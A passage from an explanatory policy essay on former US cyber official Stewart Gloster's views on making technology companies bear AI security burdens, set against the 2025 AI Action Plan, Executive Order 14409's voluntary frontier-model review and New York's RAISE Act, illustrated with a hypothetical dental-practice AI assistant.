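Two other officials applied the strategy's ideas to AI while Stewart Gloster was in office: her superior, Kemba Walden, and Jen Easterly, then head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Walden also said that shifting the burden would require more cohesive regulation of cybersecurity, according to Nextgov. Easterly said that technology companies routinely sell products full of vulnerabilities and expect customers to patch them, and that "we can't live in that world with AI", as reported in Reuters' *AI threat demands new approach to security designs* (2023).

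Stewart Gloster's known remarks from her time in office don't make this connection. She came closest after she left, in the 2024 conversation that New America summarised. She said then that working with companies had helped the government understand AI and the guardrails it needs. She calls the strategy technology-agnostic, so its principle presumably covers AI too, but the example she gave was a cloud provider.

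She was more specific about how to make companies take on the burden. On SpyCast, the host passed on a former CIA officer's proposal to fine a company a dollar a day for every person whose data it loses. She said fines might be one tool, but warned that no organisation can prevent every breach, because attackers adapt. She also suggested making software manufacturers liable for harm caused by insecure products, and creating a federal backstop for cyber insurance to cover losses too large for insurers. She said this would require "some regulation", not just rewards for good behaviour, and that there must be "accountability for these big players".

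These tools put the cost on different people. Suppose the dental practice has 4,000 patients and its AI assistant leaks all their records. The proposed fine would cost the practice $4,000 a day, even if the vendor was at fault. Software liability would let the practice recover its losses from the vendor, so it fits the strategy's principle better. An insurance backstop would help victims recover from a very large attack, but it would make products safer only if insurers demanded better security in return.

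### Her response to the AI Action Plan

In the New America conversation, Stewart Gloster predicted that a Trump administration would keep the main cyber offices but might cut their staff and budgets. She discussed the balance between innovation and regulation again with David Rothkopf on the podcast *Siliconsciousness*, in an episode titled "Rethinking the AI Agenda for the US and the World" (CAS Strategies, *Newsroom*). The episode is dated 30 October 2024 (Chartable, *Siliconsciousness*), nine months before the AI Action Plan. On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI that she had helped to draft.

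The administration published the Action Plan in July 2025. Stewart Gloster responded that it shifted the leading role from government to business, that voluntary standards were not enough, and that industry had to do more. Her article on the subject is titled "America's AI Bet: Why Industry Must Build for Trust, Not Just Speed".

Other readers of the Plan largely agree with her about the shift. Harvard University's *AI Governance at a Crossroads* (2025) concludes that companies will have to manage more of AI's risks themselves because the law doesn't require them to. *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, approvingly describes the Plan as rejecting comprehensive regulation.

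Stewart Gloster is right that the Plan leaves companies to decide how much care to take, but the government still has some work under it, including studying the risks. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* points out that the Plan gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, the job of bringing different groups together. The Plan also has the center partner with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to understand how advanced models work, although AEI considers the Plan's recommendations on this modest given the risks.

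### The duties on each side

The table lists the main duties she assigns to government and industry in the SpyCast interview, her All Tech Is Human profile and her response to the Plan.

| Duty | Who has it | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Make manufacturers answer for insecure software | Government | Software liability, perhaps fines |
| Cover the largest cyber losses | Federal government | Backstop for cyber insurance |
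| Teach people to use technology safely | Government, schools, community groups | Public campaigns and local teaching |
| Write rules around what needs protecting, not around current products | Government | Principle only |
| Provide security features for small customers | Large providers | Principle only |
| Build AI for trust as well as speed | Companies | The commercial benefits of trust |

The most specific mechanisms she proposed are for government, and they concern software in general. Her demand that industry "step up" on AI is much vaguer because it sets no standard that a company could fail to meet. For example, the dental assistant's vendor could publish a page about its commitment to trust and keep shipping a product that can read every patient's record.

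### Why a company would act without a requirement

Stewart Gloster argues that companies have a business reason to go beyond voluntary standards. She told All Tech Is Human that she presents responsibility as "a value creator, not a compliance burden", and that at Google and CrowdStrike she made the business case that security builds trust and resilience. In an article quoted by CAS Strategies, she warned that small businesses that adopt AI without prioritizing safety and security may be unable to protect their intellectual property, their customers or their competitive advantage.

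Whether it pays depends on how many customers find out about a fault. Suppose the dental assistant's vendor has 1,000 customers, each paying $5,000 a year. Because the assistant has access to too much, 20 practices a year suffer a breach that costs each $100,000, or $2 million in total. The vendor could prevent these breaches by spending $500,000 a year to narrow the assistant's access.

| What happens after the breaches | Yearly cost to the vendor of leaving the fault | Does the $500,000 fix pay? |
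|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 affected practices cancel | $100,000 | No |
| Another 100 practices hear about it and cancel | $600,000 | Yes |
| Only the 20 cancel, but the vendor must pay a quarter of their losses | $600,000 | Yes |

These figures are invented, but they show when her argument works. In the first case, the fix would save the practices four times what it costs, but the vendor has no financial reason to make it. Trust changes the vendor's decision only if enough other customers hear about the breaches, understand the cause and have a better product to switch to. A dentist probably won't learn all this and switch, though a large bank with its own security team may.

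Stewart Gloster told All Tech Is Human that better-informed customers could push companies towards safer products, but that neither government nor companies have much incentive to pay for long-term consumer education. The commercial pressure she relies on therefore depends partly on education that she says is usually neglected.

This is the best reason to prefer binding rules, and she gave a version of it in 2024, when she told SpyCast that regulation or limits of some kind would be "what will get us there". Her later appeal to industry may be what she recommends when the government won't regulate, rather than a change of mind.

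AEI argues for leaving security mostly to the market. It says governments should keep advancing the technology and deal with real harms as they appear, because compliance checklists designed for social media don't suit a technology changing this fast. Sean Cairncross, who now leads ONCD, told a security conference in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

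Cairncross has a good argument against rules that prescribe a particular test or technical fix, but it is much weaker against liability. A rule that vendors must pay for harm caused by their carelessness doesn't go out of date when a new model comes out. But liability usually compensates people after the damage, and the dental practice would have to prove that the vendor was at fault.

### US policy in December 2026

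Federal policy still relies mainly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Stewart Gloster has made no known public comment on the order.

The order sets out a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order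 Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order therefore gives the government no power to block a launch.

This review would do little to protect the dental practice, even if every developer took part. It tests whether a model could help someone attack computer systems, not whether an assistant built on the model has too much access to patient records.

Other parts of the order come closer to the 2023 strategy's principle. Trump told CISA to make security tools more accessible to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives to protect civilian federal systems. The administration seems to think it can write useful binding security rules quickly,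 at least for its own agencies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the voluntary review could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, so it is unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse or the wider access to tools.

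*White House AI order draws fresh cybersecurity scrutiny* (Tarre, 2026) reports a similar split among security executives. Shayne Higdon, who runs the security company Wallarm, welcomed the absence of licensing but said success depended on whether AI developers and infrastructure operators "actually show up". Jay Bavisi of EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, objected that nobody was vetting the Chinese models already running on American cloud platforms, though he didn't want more regulation either.

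It is hard to tell how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. An official said in August that the administration had finalised the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers may not feel free to refuse a review.

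The secrecy also weakens the commercial argument for security, because customers can't reward a developer for doing well under a framework they aren't allowed to read.

In late September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

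At least one state has gone further toward binding rules. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of powerful frontier models to report incidents of critical harm and creates a state office to oversee their transparency, according to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft covers security testing of frontier models. For the companies that build the largest models, the New York law addresses Stewart Gloster's complaint about voluntary standards, but it would probably not cover a small firm that buys access to one of those models and sells an AI dental assistant.
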